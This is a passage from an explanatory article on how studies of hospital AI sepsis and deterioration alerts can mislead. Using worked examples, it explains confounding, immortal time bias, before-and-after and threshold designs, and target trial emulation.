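The first table above shows how little such a drop proves. In that example the alert does nothing, and confounding accounts for the entire 24% reduction. Suppose doctors had ordered a blood culture before the alert for 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the unclear ones. Then 68% of the prompt group and 52% of the late group would have had one, close to the real figures of 70.1% and 51.4%. Adjusting for the order would lower the apparent reduction only from 24% to 20%, so most of the false benefit would remain. The TREWS analysis adjusted for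 many more variables, so it probably removed a larger share of its confounding. Nobody knows how much larger, because researchers can't directly measure a doctor's level of suspicion, as noted in the reply.

The critics showed that grouping patients by clinicians' response can produce a large difference in deaths even if the alert has no effect and standard adjustments are made, but they didn't show that this happened at Johns Hopkins. The developers showed that the confounder the critics named was weaker than the critics had assumed, and that most of the association remained after adjusting for markers of it. Neither side could say what would have happened without the alert. A prompt response may have saved some of these patients, but the data can't rule out that TREWS saved none.

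The reply also includes a figure that supports the critics more than the reply acknowledges. Doctors had already ordered a blood culture for 4,324 of the 6,877 patients (63%) when the alert went off. For these patients, the alert can hardly have been the first hint of an infection, although it may still have sped up treatment.

Researchers have raised a similar concern about a sepsis model from Epic, a large vendor of electronic records. They suspect that some of its input data encode what clinicians already think, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024). *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 53% when the researchers used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

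Prompt confirmation of a TREWS alert was associated with antibiotic orders almost two hours earlier, which may reflect a real benefit because many studies link early antibiotics to survival in sepsis. But most of those studies also compare patients whose doctors acted quickly with patients whose doctors did not. *Risk of Misleading Conclusions in Observational Studies of Time-to-Antibiotics and Mortality* (2023) points out that influential studies often adjusted for few patient characteristics and assumed that every hour of delay was equally harmful.

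### Patients who die before anyone can respond

A clinician can respond to an alert only while the patient is alive, and this can distort a comparison even when clinicians choose patients at random. Suppose an alert with no effect goes off for 1,000 patients, and researchers compare those whose clinicians responded within three hours with everyone else. Twenty patients die within the three hours, before anyone opens the alert. Clinicians respond to a random half of the other 980, and 10% of each half die later. The death rate is then 10% among patients whose clinicians responded and about 13.5% among everyone else, because all 20 early deaths are counted in the second group.

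| | Patients | Deaths in the first three hours | Later deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response within three hours | 490 | 0 | 49 | 10.0% |
| No response within three hours | 510 | 20 | 49 | 13.5% |

The useless alert appears to cut deaths by 26% because patients who died before a clinician responded to it are counted in the no-response group. Everyone in the response group therefore survived at least until the response, which is why epidemiologists call this immortal time bias.

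Hernán, Sauer and colleagues explained in 2016 that the bias arises when follow-up doesn't start at the same time as patients become eligible and join a treatment group. Here follow-up starts at the alert, but a patient's group remains undecided for up to three hours. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning patients to groups at the start. A partial remedy is to start follow-up three hours after the alert and include only patients who are still alive. The death rate is then 10% in both groups. However, the study can no longer detect whether the alert prevents deaths in the first three hours, which might be its main benefit.

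The bias grows with the length of the period in which doctors can consult the tool. Suppose they can do so at any time during a hospital stay, and researchers compare patients whose doctors ever consulted it with patients whose doctors never did. Of 1,000 patients, 50 die on the first day, before anyone has consulted the tool. Doctors then consult it for half of the remaining 950, and 25 patients in each half die. The death rate is 25 ÷ 475, or 5.3%, among users and 75 ÷ 525, or 14.3%, among non-users, who include the 50 patients who died on the first day. The tool has no effect, but it appears to prevent more than 60% of deaths. Patients who went home well on the first day would also count as non-users, which would pull the result the other way.

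For TREWS the window was only three hours. Going by the adjusted death rates, about 470 patients in the comparison group died, and roughly 100 of them would have had to die within three hours of the alert to explain the whole difference between the groups. That seems implausible, so immortal time bias is a much weaker objection to the TREWS result than confounding. Lévesque, Hanley and colleagues note that the bias can favour the treated group but is not difficult to identify and avoid. Researchers can usually check for it by counting the patients who died before the window closed.

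### Keen clinicians, early adopters and complete records

The clinicians who use a tool may also differ from those who don't. At the TREWS hospitals, clinicians' characteristics predicted a prompt answer to the alert better than patients' did. Emergency department staff and clinicians who had recently used the alert were each about 22% more likely to answer within three hours.

Suppose two groups of doctors each treat 1,000 identical patients with sepsis. Every patient triggers an alert, but the alerts have no effect on deaths. The death rate is 8% among patients of the more careful doctors, who respond promptly to 80% of alerts, and 12% among patients of the less careful doctors, who respond promptly to 30%. Of the 1,100 patients whose doctors respond promptly, 100 die (9.1%), compared with 100 of the other 900 (11.1%). Prompt response therefore appears to cut deaths by 18%, about the size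 of the result reported for TREWS. Adjusting for the patients' condition would not help, because both groups of doctors have identical patients. A researcher would have to compare patients of the same doctor, and even then a doctor may respond more slowly on a bad night, when the rest of the care is also worse.

Hospitals that adopt a tool early may be unusual in the same way. Cleveland Clinic (2025), which was installing Bayesian Health's software across its hospitals in the United States, said it had focused heavily on sepsis for several years and had a dedicated sepsis emergency team at its main campus. It said these efforts had already improved survival. If researchers compared its death rate with that of hospitals without the software, they would credit the software with the team's effect on survival.

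Excluding patients with incomplete records can also mislead. Suppose doctors respond promptly to the alert for one group of 1,000 patients and late for another, and 100 patients die in each group. Everyone in the prompt group has a lactate result, because doctors who confirm the alert order the test. In the late group, doctors order it mainly for patients who get worse, so only 500 have a result, including 80 of the 100 who die. If researchers drop everyone without a result, the death rates are 10% and 16%, and a prompt response seems to cut the death rate by more than a third.

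Exclusions affected some of the secondary outcomes in the TREWS study too. Adams and colleagues reported that patients with prompt confirmation stayed in hospital about nine hours less, but only among survivors. If a prompt response saved some very ill patients, their long stays would make this reduction look smaller. The measure of worsening organ failure left out patients who moved to a hospice or another hospital within 72 hours.

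### What happened to TREWS after 2022

Later descriptions of the result often leave out the comparison behind it. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Study Shows Johns Hopkins AI System Catches Sepsis Sooner* (2022), Saria said "we're seeing lives saved". Cleveland Clinic, which has invested in Bayesian Health, wrote that the software's accuracy and high adoption "led to" an 18% relative reduction in mortality. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial that showed reduced mortality, although the study was not randomised. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) more cautiously calls the result an association and notes that confounding may remain because clinicians' responses were not randomised.

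Newer figures from hospitals repeat the same comparison or measure something else. In MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health’s Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026), a medical director at MemorialCare, which uses the software, reports mortality 3.6 percentage points lower "when providers engage" with the flag. He also says time to antibiotics halves when they engage within the first hour. These figures are open to every objection above because they don't include the death rate among all patients with sepsis before and after the launch. MemorialCare also redesigned its sepsis care when it installed the software. Cleveland Clinic's pilot at one hospital found ten times fewer false alerts than with its older tools and 46% more identified cases, but the published results do not include deaths.

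The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the commercial product in April 2026 on the basis of its accuracy. According to the FDA (2026), the company tested it on 7,732 hospital visits. Physicians determined which visits involved sepsis, with a computer screen used for clearly negative cases. The software flagged 185 of the 233 visits with sepsis (79.4%) within 24 hours of onset. It missed the company's target, which was for the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 80%. Of the individual flags, 11.7% were correct. The agency considered all the accuracy results together and judged the product substantially equivalent to an earlier sepsis device. Its summary contains no data on deaths. In September 2026, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, had approved an add-on payment for the device.

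No controlled study comparing deaths among patients with and without TREWS, randomised or not, seems to have been published by December 2026, although the 2022 study called for large randomised trials. A randomised trial of a different sepsis score has begun in the same state. University of Maryland, Baltimore's *UMMS Sepsis Early Prediction Score (SEPSys) and RESCUE Score Combined Clinical Trial* has a start date of February 2026 and a planned enrolment of 150,000 patients. It tests one score that predicts sepsis within four hours and another that predicts deterioration such as cardiac arrest. Every site will eventually get the scores, in random order, so patients at sites still waiting provide the comparison group that the TREWS study lacked.

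## Before-and-after studies, staggered rollouts and alert thresholds

A before-and-after study compares everyone admitted after an alert went live with everyone admitted before. It groups patients by admission date rather than by how their clinicians responded, so patients whose alerts nobody answered are still counted. The design is also practical, because the records already exist and the software often goes live across a whole building on one day. A randomised trial may be impractical because of cost, technical difficulty or ethical concerns, as Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*. But anything else that changed between the two periods can also affect a before-and-after comparison.

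### Eleven hospitals in New Jersey

In July 2026 Thomas Nahass and colleagues published a large study of this kind in *NEJM AI*. Their employer, the New Jersey hospital group RWJBarnabas Health, uses the Epic Deterioration Index, which Epic's record system calculates for each inpatient every 15 minutes. The index runs from 0 to 100 and draws on 31 items, including vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments. When a patient's score passes 60, the system messages the phones of the hospital's rapid response team, critical care staff who go to patients getting worse on ordinary wards. It sends no message if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or a sepsis alert in the past six hours, according to *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026).

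The researchers studied 23,132 patients who reached the alert level at 11 hospitals. After the rollout, the death rate in this group fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. The rapid response team attended 37.5% of these patients, up from 25.3%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

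After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. The reduction was 24% before adjustment, so measured differences between the patients explain about a quarter of the apparent improvement. Pennic describes the result as an 18% reduction in mortality, which confuses odds with risk. If the death rate starts at 23.1%, an 18% reduction in odds lowers it to about 19.8%, a relative reduction of 14%.

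The extra visits are too few to explain that drop by themselves. The team saw an additional 12.2% of high-risk patients. If only those patients benefited, each extra visit would have had to lower the risk of death by 27 percentage points on average, more than their average risk to begin with. The alerts may also have brought the team sooner to patients it would have visited anyway. Spread over everyone the team saw, the drop is about nine points per visit, which is still large but more plausible.

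The alerts were also only one of several changes. After the pandemic, the group's leaders concluded that its death rates could be lower. Cheney reports in *RWJBarnabas Initiatives Reduce Hospital Mortality Rate by 20%* (2024) that they introduced a sepsis alert with a standard set of orders, began reviewing deaths for lessons, and worked on staffing, beds and ventilator care in intensive care. In June 2024 the chief medical officer, Andy Anderson, said that mortality across the group had fallen by 20% in two years. But according to Becker's Hospital Review, the deterioration alerts started as a pilot at one hospital in May 2023, spread to three more later that year and reached the whole group only in March 2024. Most of the hospitals had used them for about three months when Anderson spoke, so other causes probably explain much of the fall. If those causes were still at work during the study,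 a before-and-after comparison that did not correct for the trend would wrongly attribute their effect to the alerts.

Nahass and colleagues credit the combination of staff education, greater awareness and notifications, not the score alone. A hospital might get much of the same benefit from a simpler score. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital visits. One machine-learning model did best, but the National Early Warning Score, which nurses can add up by hand, came second.

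### Trends, new staff and bad years

Hospital mortality can drift for years for reasons unrelated to software. For example, a hospital's mortality might fall by 0.1 percentage points every quarter, from 5.7% to 5.0% over two years. The hospital then switches on an alert that has no effect, and mortality keeps falling at the same pace for another year. It averages 5.35% in the two years before the launch and 4.75% in the year after, so the alert appears to have reduced mortality by 11%.

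Hospitals often add staff when they introduce an AI tool. WellSpan, a US hospital group, set up a team of remote nurses to receive its sepsis alerts, assess each patient and recommend a response to the staff on site. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, reports that hospital mortality fell in a little over two years. That figure doesn't separate the effect of the alerts from the effect of the extra nurses.

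Hospitals also tend to buy a tool after a bad year. Among 12 hospitals that each admit 2,000 patients a year, of whom 5% die on average, the unluckiest will have around 116 deaths in a given year instead of 100, by chance alone. If it then installs an alert and has an average year, its deaths fall by 14% even if the alert does nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Ballad Health, another US group, brought in predictive tools after a warning sign in its figures for complex cardiac patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Improving mortality outcomes*. It later reported 14% lower mortality from sepsis.

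Ballad also worked on its coding and documentation, which can lower an adjusted death rate without any change in care. Hospitals often adjust death rates by dividing the number of deaths by the number expected from the illnesses in patients' records. With 100 deaths and 100 expected, the ratio is 1. If staff start recording diabetes and kidney disease that earlier notes left out, the expected number might rise to 110, and the ratio for the same 100 deaths drops to 0.91.

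### More diagnoses, the same number of deaths

Sepsis figures are especially easy to distort because no single test confirms or rules out sepsis, and an alert prompts doctors to look for it. In the example below, a hospital admits 20,000 patients in the year before it introduces an alert and 20,000 in the year after. The alert leads doctors to diagnose 250 mild cases that they would previously have treated as ordinary infections. Five of these patients die, and they would also have died without the diagnosis.

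| | Before the alert | After the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patients diagnosed with sepsis | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Deaths among them | 150 | 155 |
| Deaths among all other patients | 250 | 245 |
| Death rate per diagnosed case | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| Death rate per admission | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Sepsis mortality falls by 17% even though the hospital has saved no additional patients. The rate in the last row avoids this problem because the alert can't change who counts as admitted. But a study that uses this rate needs many more patients, since most admissions don't involve sepsis.

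The New Jersey study could have a milder version of this problem. If nurses check vital signs more often after a rollout, patients have more chances to briefly score above 60, and the high-risk group then includes people who are less ill. Rutgers Health reports deaths only within that group.

Decisions about end-of-life care can also change how many deaths a study counts. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) followed two ward areas in a UK hospital that began sending abnormal vital signs automatically to a rapid response team. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263, while do-not-resuscitate orders rose from 99 to 135. A response team may notice that a patient is dying and talk to the family about comfort care. If the patient then moves to comfort care, a study that counts only non-palliative deaths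 would exclude that death.

### Projecting the old trend

An interrupted time series uses outcomes from many points before the launch to estimate what would have happened without it. The simplest version fits this equation:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Aₜ + β₃(t − T)Aₜ

Here Yₜ is mortality in quarter t, T is the quarter of the launch, and Aₜ is 0 before the launch and 1 after it. β₁ is the trend before the launch, β₂ is any sudden jump at the launch, and β₃ is any change in the trend afterwards. In the hospital with steadily falling mortality, β₁ is −0.1 and both β₂ and β₃ are zero, so the analysis correctly shows no effect from the alert.

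Projection can also make a benefit look larger. *Reduction in hospital-wide mortality after implementation of a rapid response team*, a study of a hospital that introduced such a team without AI, reports that mortality fell from 15.50 to 13.74 per 1,000 discharges, or 139 fewer deaths than at the old rate. Comparing the results with a projection of the previous three years' trend raised the estimate to 264. Patients' recorded illnesses had also become more severe, possibly because patients were sicker or because their notes were more complete.

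Nemati and Shashikumar, who criticised the TREWS study for comparing patients according to clinicians' responses, used a time series to evaluate their own sepsis model, COMPOSER. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes its use in two emergency departments in San Diego. Every hour, a neural network estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis within four hours. If the risk is high, a nurse who opens the patient's chart sees a warning with the main reasons for it and can message the doctor. The software went live on 7 December 2022.

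| | Before (705 days) | Projected without the alert | After (145 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5,065 | – | 1,152 |
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received the full set of recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |

The researchers report a drop in mortality of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), equivalent to 22 fewer deaths in five months. Mortality fell only 0.8 points from the earlier rate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other 1.1 points come from the projection that mortality would otherwise have risen. The projection took account of the season, patient numbers, COVID-19 and how ill patients were. A rise in winter is plausible, but the baseline started in January 2021, so it covered fewer than two full winters, both during the pandemic.

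The diagnosis problem could also affect this study. Boussina and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if the records showed signs of organ failure, a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, and a sepsis warning may prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. After the launch, cases rose from 7.2 to 7.9 a day while deaths among them stayed at about 0.75 a day, so the death rate fell because more patients were diagnosed, not because fewer died each day. This doesn't prove that the alert failed, because winter brings more infections, and the median severity score and lactate level were the same in both periods, which makes a large influx of mild cases less likely.

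Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two sites, a hospital that serves many poorer patients. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group from the same period, because both departments used the model. They also acknowledge that they did not examine harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. They say that no other improvement project ran at the time, though nurses received training and frequent feedback as part of this project.

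### Wards that did not get the alert

A comparison group from the same period helps to separate the alert from everything that affects the whole hospital. Suppose mortality falls from 5.0% to 4.2% on the wards that get an alert and from 4.8% to 4.3% on wards that do not. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

effect = (4.2 − 5.0) − (4.3 − 4.8) = −0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3 percentage points

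The method relies on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that without the alert, mortality on the rollout wards would have changed by the same number of points as on the comparison wards. The two sets of wards can start with different mortality. Researchers can check whether mortality in the two groups moved together over several years before the launch, or pretend that the launch happened a year earlier and see whether the formula gives an effect of zero. If the rollout wards had already been improving by 0.3 points a year more than the others, the whole effect in the example could disappear. Passing these checks does not prove the assumption, because the trends could still have separated after the launch, for instance if the rollout wards also got a new senior doctor.

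When rollout and comparison wards start with very different mortality rates, an alert's estimated effect can depend on whether the study compares absolute or relative changes. If mortality falls from 10% to 8% on rollout wards and from 2% to 1% on comparison wards, the absolute fall is one percentage point larger on the rollout wards, so the alert appears to save one patient in 100. But mortality fell by only a fifth on the rollout wards and by half on the comparison wards, so in relative terms the alert looks harmful.

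The method also needs many patients, since it combines the random error of four death rates. With 5,000 patients per rate, the confidence interval around the 0.3-point effect would run from 1.5 points lower to 0.9 points higher. Excluding zero would take about 75,000 patients per rate.

Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) used comparison wards to evaluate CHARTwatch, an early warning system for general medicine patients at a Toronto hospital. Its program runs every hour and sends high-risk alerts to the phones of doctors and the charge nurse, who also gets two emails a day listing patients on the wards, as *From compute to care* explains. The comparison patients were on the heart, kidney and lung wards, which did not have the system. The SGEM (2024), a podcast whose initials stand for the Skeptics' Guide to Emergency Medicine, gives these results for non-palliative patients:

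| | November 2016 – June 2020 | November 2020 – June 2022 | Adjusted relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine (13,649 patients) | 2.1% died | 1.6% died | 0.74 (0.55 to 1.00) |
| Heart, kidney and lung wards (8,470 patients) | 2.1% died | 1.9% died | 0.89 (0.63 to 1.28) |

Mortality fell by 26% on the wards with CHARTwatch, but it also fell on the other wards. The unadjusted drop was 0.3 percentage points larger with CHARTwatch. The ratio of the two relative risks is 0.83, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.52 to 1.32 if the two groups are independent. Although the drop was statistically significant only on the CHARTwatch wards, the data can't show that the two drops differ.

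The pandemic makes it hard to assume parallel trends. Verma and colleagues excluded patients with COVID-19 or influenza, but a general medicine ward, which takes many patients with infections, probably changed more during those years than a heart ward. The researchers warn against concluding that the system caused the reduction. The SGEM adds that reclassifying seven patients' outcomes would have made the general medicine result non-significant. Several of the study's researchers invented CHARTwatch and may acquire a stake in the company that bought it.

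Closely matched comparison groups would strengthen a before-and-after study. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a US study that compared, over 11 quarters, 94 nursing homes whose record system had an AI feature with 124 that used the same system without it. A change in the record system itself would therefore affect both groups.

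When wards or hospitals adopt a tool at different times, those that don't have it yet can serve as the comparison group. In the example below, the alert works on every ward and works better once staff have used it for a while.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early wards | 5.0% | 4.5%, alert on | 4.0%, alert on |
| Late wards | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.5%, alert on |

Between periods 1 and 2, the late wards are a fair comparison and the estimated effect is −0.5 points. Between periods 2 and 3, mortality falls by 0.5 points on both sets of wards, so comparing the late wards with the early ones shows no effect. The usual regression for staggered rollouts combines the two comparisons, while newer methods use only wards that do not yet have the alert as the comparison group. Managers may also introduce a new tool first on the wards best prepared for it, a problem that a stepped-wedge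 trial avoids by randomizing the order.

### Patients just above and just below the threshold

An alert threshold creates another comparison. A patient who scores 64.9 on a deterioration index is almost as ill as one who scores 65.1, and a slightly different blood pressure reading could have swapped them. If the alert goes off at 65, only one of them gets it. A regression discontinuity study plots the outcome against the score, fits a line on each side of the threshold and measures the gap between the lines where they meet it:

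effect at 65 = (rate just above 65) − (rate just below 65)

Gallo and colleagues applied this to the same Epic index at Stanford Hospital, where a score of 65 triggered an alert for the patient's nurse and doctor to meet and go through a checklist. Four general medical units adopted it during 2021. Of about 9,900 patients, 771 reached the threshold. The researchers used each patient's highest score and compared 350 patients up to seven points above the threshold with 603 up to seven points below it.

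| Outcome | Difference at the threshold, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid response call, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
| Transfer to intensive care | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
| Rapid response call or cardiac arrest | −4.1 | −11.3 to 3.1 |
| Death in hospital | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |

The design assumes that only the alert changes at a score of 65 and that nobody manipulates scores to move them across that threshold. Gallo and colleagues found no sign of scores bunching on one side, and patients' age and other illnesses did not change abruptly at the threshold. They also ran the analysis on 1,731 patients from before the launch or from other units, whose scores the software had calculated without sending alerts. They found no significant gap at the threshold in this group, as expected if the alert caused the gap in the main analysis.

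One weakness is that a patient's highest score can depend on care given after the alert. Gallo and colleagues argue that this would hide a benefit rather than create one. The main result is also fragile because its interval contains zero when the comparison includes patients more than nine points from the threshold.

It's also unclear how well the combined outcome reflects patients' health. At Stanford, a drop in rapid response calls counted as a success, but in New Jersey, where the same index's alerts went to the response team, calls rose by almost half. A doctor already at the bedside may see no need to call the team, so fewer calls may not mean that fewer patients got worse. The result for deaths is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm.

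Gallo and colleagues' estimate applies only to patients who score close to 65. They point out that staff may already have noticed a patient who scores 90, and that one who scores 30 has little risk to reduce. The estimate could help a hospital decide whether to move the threshold by a few points, but it doesn't give the effect of the alert on everyone who triggers it. They suggest changing the threshold and repeating the analysis to learn about other patients.

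### Instrumental variables

When clinicians can choose whether to use AI software, researchers sometimes look for an instrumental variable, a factor that influences that choice but is unrelated to the patient, including how ill the patient is. The factor must affect outcomes only through use of the software.

A staff rota might provide one. On some shifts a nurse who trains colleagues to use the tool is present, and doctors consult it for 70% of patients. On other shifts they consult it for 30%. If 4.8% of patients die when the trainer is present and 5.0% when she is away, then

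effect of using the tool = (4.8 − 5.0) ÷ (0.70 − 0.30) = −0.5 percentage points.

This is the effect on patients whose doctors consulted the tool only because the trainer was present. It does not cover patients whose doctors would have consulted the tool anyway, or would not have consulted it even with the trainer there.

Hospital records can show that the trainer's presence increases use of the tool, but they can't rule out that it affects patients in other ways. A nurse who volunteers to train colleagues may also be unusually good at spotting illness. If her own skill lowers mortality by 0.1 points on her shifts, the tool's real effect is −0.25 points, half the estimate. Dividing by the difference in use magnifies such errors, especially when that difference is small. If doctors used the tool for 50% of patients when she was there and 40% when she wasn't, the same 0.1 points would add a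 percentage point to the apparent benefit.

Comparing patients by when a tool was available can also mislead. If the tool is available only during the day, patients who arrive at night may be sicker and see fewer staff. An unplanned software failure is closer to random, but the same fault may cut off laboratory results and drug charts, which would harm patients whether or not the AI helped.

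## Adjusting observational data, and tests of whether it works

Many hospitals have no threshold, staff rota or second set of wards that would allow a fair comparison of care with and without the AI. Researchers then have only the records of patients whose clinicians did or did not use it, and they try to adjust statistically for differences between the two groups. Drug researchers have done this for decades, and randomised trials have often shown whether their results were right.

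### Writing out the trial

Target trial emulation means writing down the randomised trial one would have run and then copying its rules in existing records. The trial of a ward alert set out earlier compared wards with and without the software. Records like those from the TREWS hospitals can't reproduce it, because every patient there had the alert. They could support a trial of two ways of responding:

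| Item | The trial | Its copy in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults whose sepsis alert goes off before they have had antibiotics, except those receiving only comfort care | The same, judged only on what the record contained when the alert went off |
| Strategies | A: a clinician opens the alert and examines the patient within three hours, then treats as he or she sees fit. B: nobody opens the alert for three hours, and usual care continues. | The same, using the software's log of who opened each alert and when |
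| Assignment | By chance, when the alert goes off | By what clinicians did, with adjustment for recorded differences between patients |
| Time zero | The alert | The alert |
| Follow-up | From the alert until death or day 30 | The same, using death registers for patients who have gone home |
| Outcome | Death from any cause | The same |
| Estimand | The difference in 30-day risk of death if all eligible patients received A rather than B | The same |
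| Analysis | Compare the two groups, allowing for staff who departed from the strategy | Clone, censor and weight |

Observational studies can easily break the eligibility rule. The TREWS study, for example, analysed only flagged patients who had sepsis, but doctors may not be able to confirm sepsis until hours after the alert, and a trial can't enrol people based on a future diagnosis.

Time zero is the moment when a patient becomes eligible, joins a group and starts being followed. Randomisation fixes it in a trial, but researchers who use records have to choose it. Hubbard, Gatsonis and colleagues (2024), in *“Target Trial Emulation” for Observational Studies*, explain how this can bias the results, using a study of two Covid-19 vaccines that started follow-up at the first dose. Grouping people by whether they later got a second dose would have caused immortal time bias. Starting follow-up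 at the second dose would have caused selection bias by leaving out everyone who never got one.

The same choice arises with an alert that clinicians have three hours to answer. In the earlier example of a useless alert, 20 of 1,000 patients die before anyone opens it, clinicians respond to a random half of the other 980, and 10% of each half die later. A simple comparison made the alert look useful. The clone-censor-weight method corrects this in three steps:

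1. Clone. When the alert goes off, every patient's record fits both strategies. Researchers copy each record and put one copy under each strategy, so both have 1,000 patients.
2. Censor. They stop following a copy once the patient's care departs from its strategy. Under "no response", 490 copies drop out when a clinician responds. Under "response within three hours", the 490 patients still waiting drop out at the three-hour mark. The 20 early deaths count under both strategies, because those patients' care had not yet departed from either.
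3. Weight. The 490 copies left under each strategy have to represent all 980 patients who survived the early period, so each counts twice. The 49 later deaths become 98.

Each strategy then has 20 + 98 = 118 deaths per 1,000, or 11.8%, and equal death rates are the correct result for a useless alert. This method counts the early deaths, which the partial remedy of starting follow-up at three hours leaves out.

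A weight of two is correct here only because clinicians responded to a random half of patients. If they respond to 80% of patients with a fever, a feverish patient's copy needs a weight of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 under "response" and 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 under "no response". Researchers can calculate these weights only from recorded characteristics, so the method removes immortal time bias but leaves any confounding by unrecorded factors.

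*Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from cancer research. One study examined whether a shorter course of chemotherapy for colon cancer worsens survival. When researchers grouped patients by how long their treatment had lasted, those on the shorter course died at more than three times the rate of the others (hazard ratio 3.33). This comparison was biased because patients who die early can't complete a long course. With cloning, the hazard ratio was 0.96, the same as in a randomised trial, although the interval was wide (0.43 to 2.14). In another example, long-term statin users appeared to have 77% lower odds of lung cancer than non-users. Researchers found no effect on cancer (hazard ratio 1.02) when they instead compared people who started a statin with people who did not, beginning a new emulated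 trial at regular intervals. An alert study could similarly start a new emulated trial each time a patient's alert goes off.

Such errors are common. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites a sample of 200 observational drug studies published in 2022, of which 70% had at least one bias caused by the study's design. Studies that set out to emulate a trial often don't report enough for readers to check them, according to *Reporting of Observational Studies Explicitly Aiming to Emulate Randomized Trials*, a review of 200 such studies. The TARGET statement, published in 2025, is a 21-item checklist meant to fix this. Researchers must state each part of the trial they had in mind and how they emulated it in their data, as *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline* explains. A study that follows the checklist can still be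 wrong, and Hansford and Islam's group warn against using it to score quality.

### Propensity scores and weighting

A propensity score is the probability that a patient receives a treatment, given what the records show about that patient. Inverse probability weighting uses this score to rebalance the treated and untreated groups. It gives each patient a weight of 1 ÷ the probability of the care they received, so patients whose care was unusual for someone like them count for more.

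In an earlier example, a tool cut every patient's risk of death by 20%, but doctors consulted it mostly for hard cases. Patients whose doctors consulted it died more often (6.1% against 4.4%), so it looked harmful. If the records show which cases were hard, weighting corrects this:

| Patients | Number | Deaths | Propensity score | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
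| Hard case, tool consulted | 700 | 56 | 0.7 | 1 ÷ 0.7 | 1,000 | 80 |
| Hard case, not consulted | 300 | 30 | 0.7 | 1 ÷ 0.3 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Easy case, tool consulted | 300 | 4.8 | 0.3 | 1 ÷ 0.3 | 1,000 | 16 |
| Easy case, not consulted | 700 | 14 | 0.3 | 1 ÷ 0.7 | 1,000 | 20 |

Both weighted groups contain 1,000 hard and 1,000 easy cases. The death rate is 96 ÷ 2,000 = 4.8% with the tool and 120 ÷ 2,000 = 6.0% without it, a relative reduction of 20%.

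Propensity score matching uses the same scores to pair each patient who had the tool with a similar one who did not. Here it would make 300 pairs of hard cases and 300 of easy ones. It would also find death rates of 4.8% and 6.0%, but would discard 800 of the 2,000 patients.

Studies usually estimate the propensity score from dozens of variables with a regression model. Each variable must be measured before time zero. Adjusting for how soon patients got antibiotics after an alert, for example, would remove from the estimate any benefit that came from faster treatment. Scores near 0 or 1 can let a few patients decide the result, because a patient who had a 1% chance of the care they received gets a weight of 100. If doctors always answer alerts for patients in shock, the records contain no unanswered alerts for such patients to compare, and weighting cannot fix that.

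Matching and weighting both assume that the records contain every factor that affects both who gets the AI-assisted care and how patients fare. If nobody had recorded which cases were hard, every patient's estimated score would be 0.5 and every weight 2, and the tool would look as harmful as it did before adjustment, even with more patients.

Some newer methods model both which patients get the treatment and what their outcomes are. Statisticians call these methods doubly robust because the estimate is sound if either model is correct. But both models use the same records, so neither can include a factor that wasn't recorded.

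### Looking for confounding that remains

Researchers can sometimes detect the effects of a factor that nobody recorded. One way is to use a negative control, which is either an outcome that the treatment under study can't have changed or a treatment that can't have changed the outcome under study. Any apparent effect must then come from bias or chance. The coin-flip alert that Nemati and colleagues invented to criticise the TREWS study was a negative control treatment.

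A hospital that first ran its alert in silent mode, hidden from doctors, already has the data for another test. Researchers could compare patients whom a doctor happened to examine within three hours of a hidden alert with patients who were not examined that soon. If the gap in survival between these groups was as large as the gap between patients with and without prompt responses after the launch, the later gap would not be evidence that the alert helped.

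*Emulation of placebo-controlled index trials using observational data* describes how a negative control worked in a study of spironolactone, a heart failure drug, based on US Medicare claims. The drug should not affect deaths from causes other than heart disease, but the records suggested that it did. The researchers used the size of this false effect to correct their other results:

| Outcome | Relative risk before correction | After correction | Hazard ratio in the randomised trial |
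|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay for heart failure, cardiac arrest or cardiovascular death | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Death from any cause | 1.14 | 1.04 | 0.83 |

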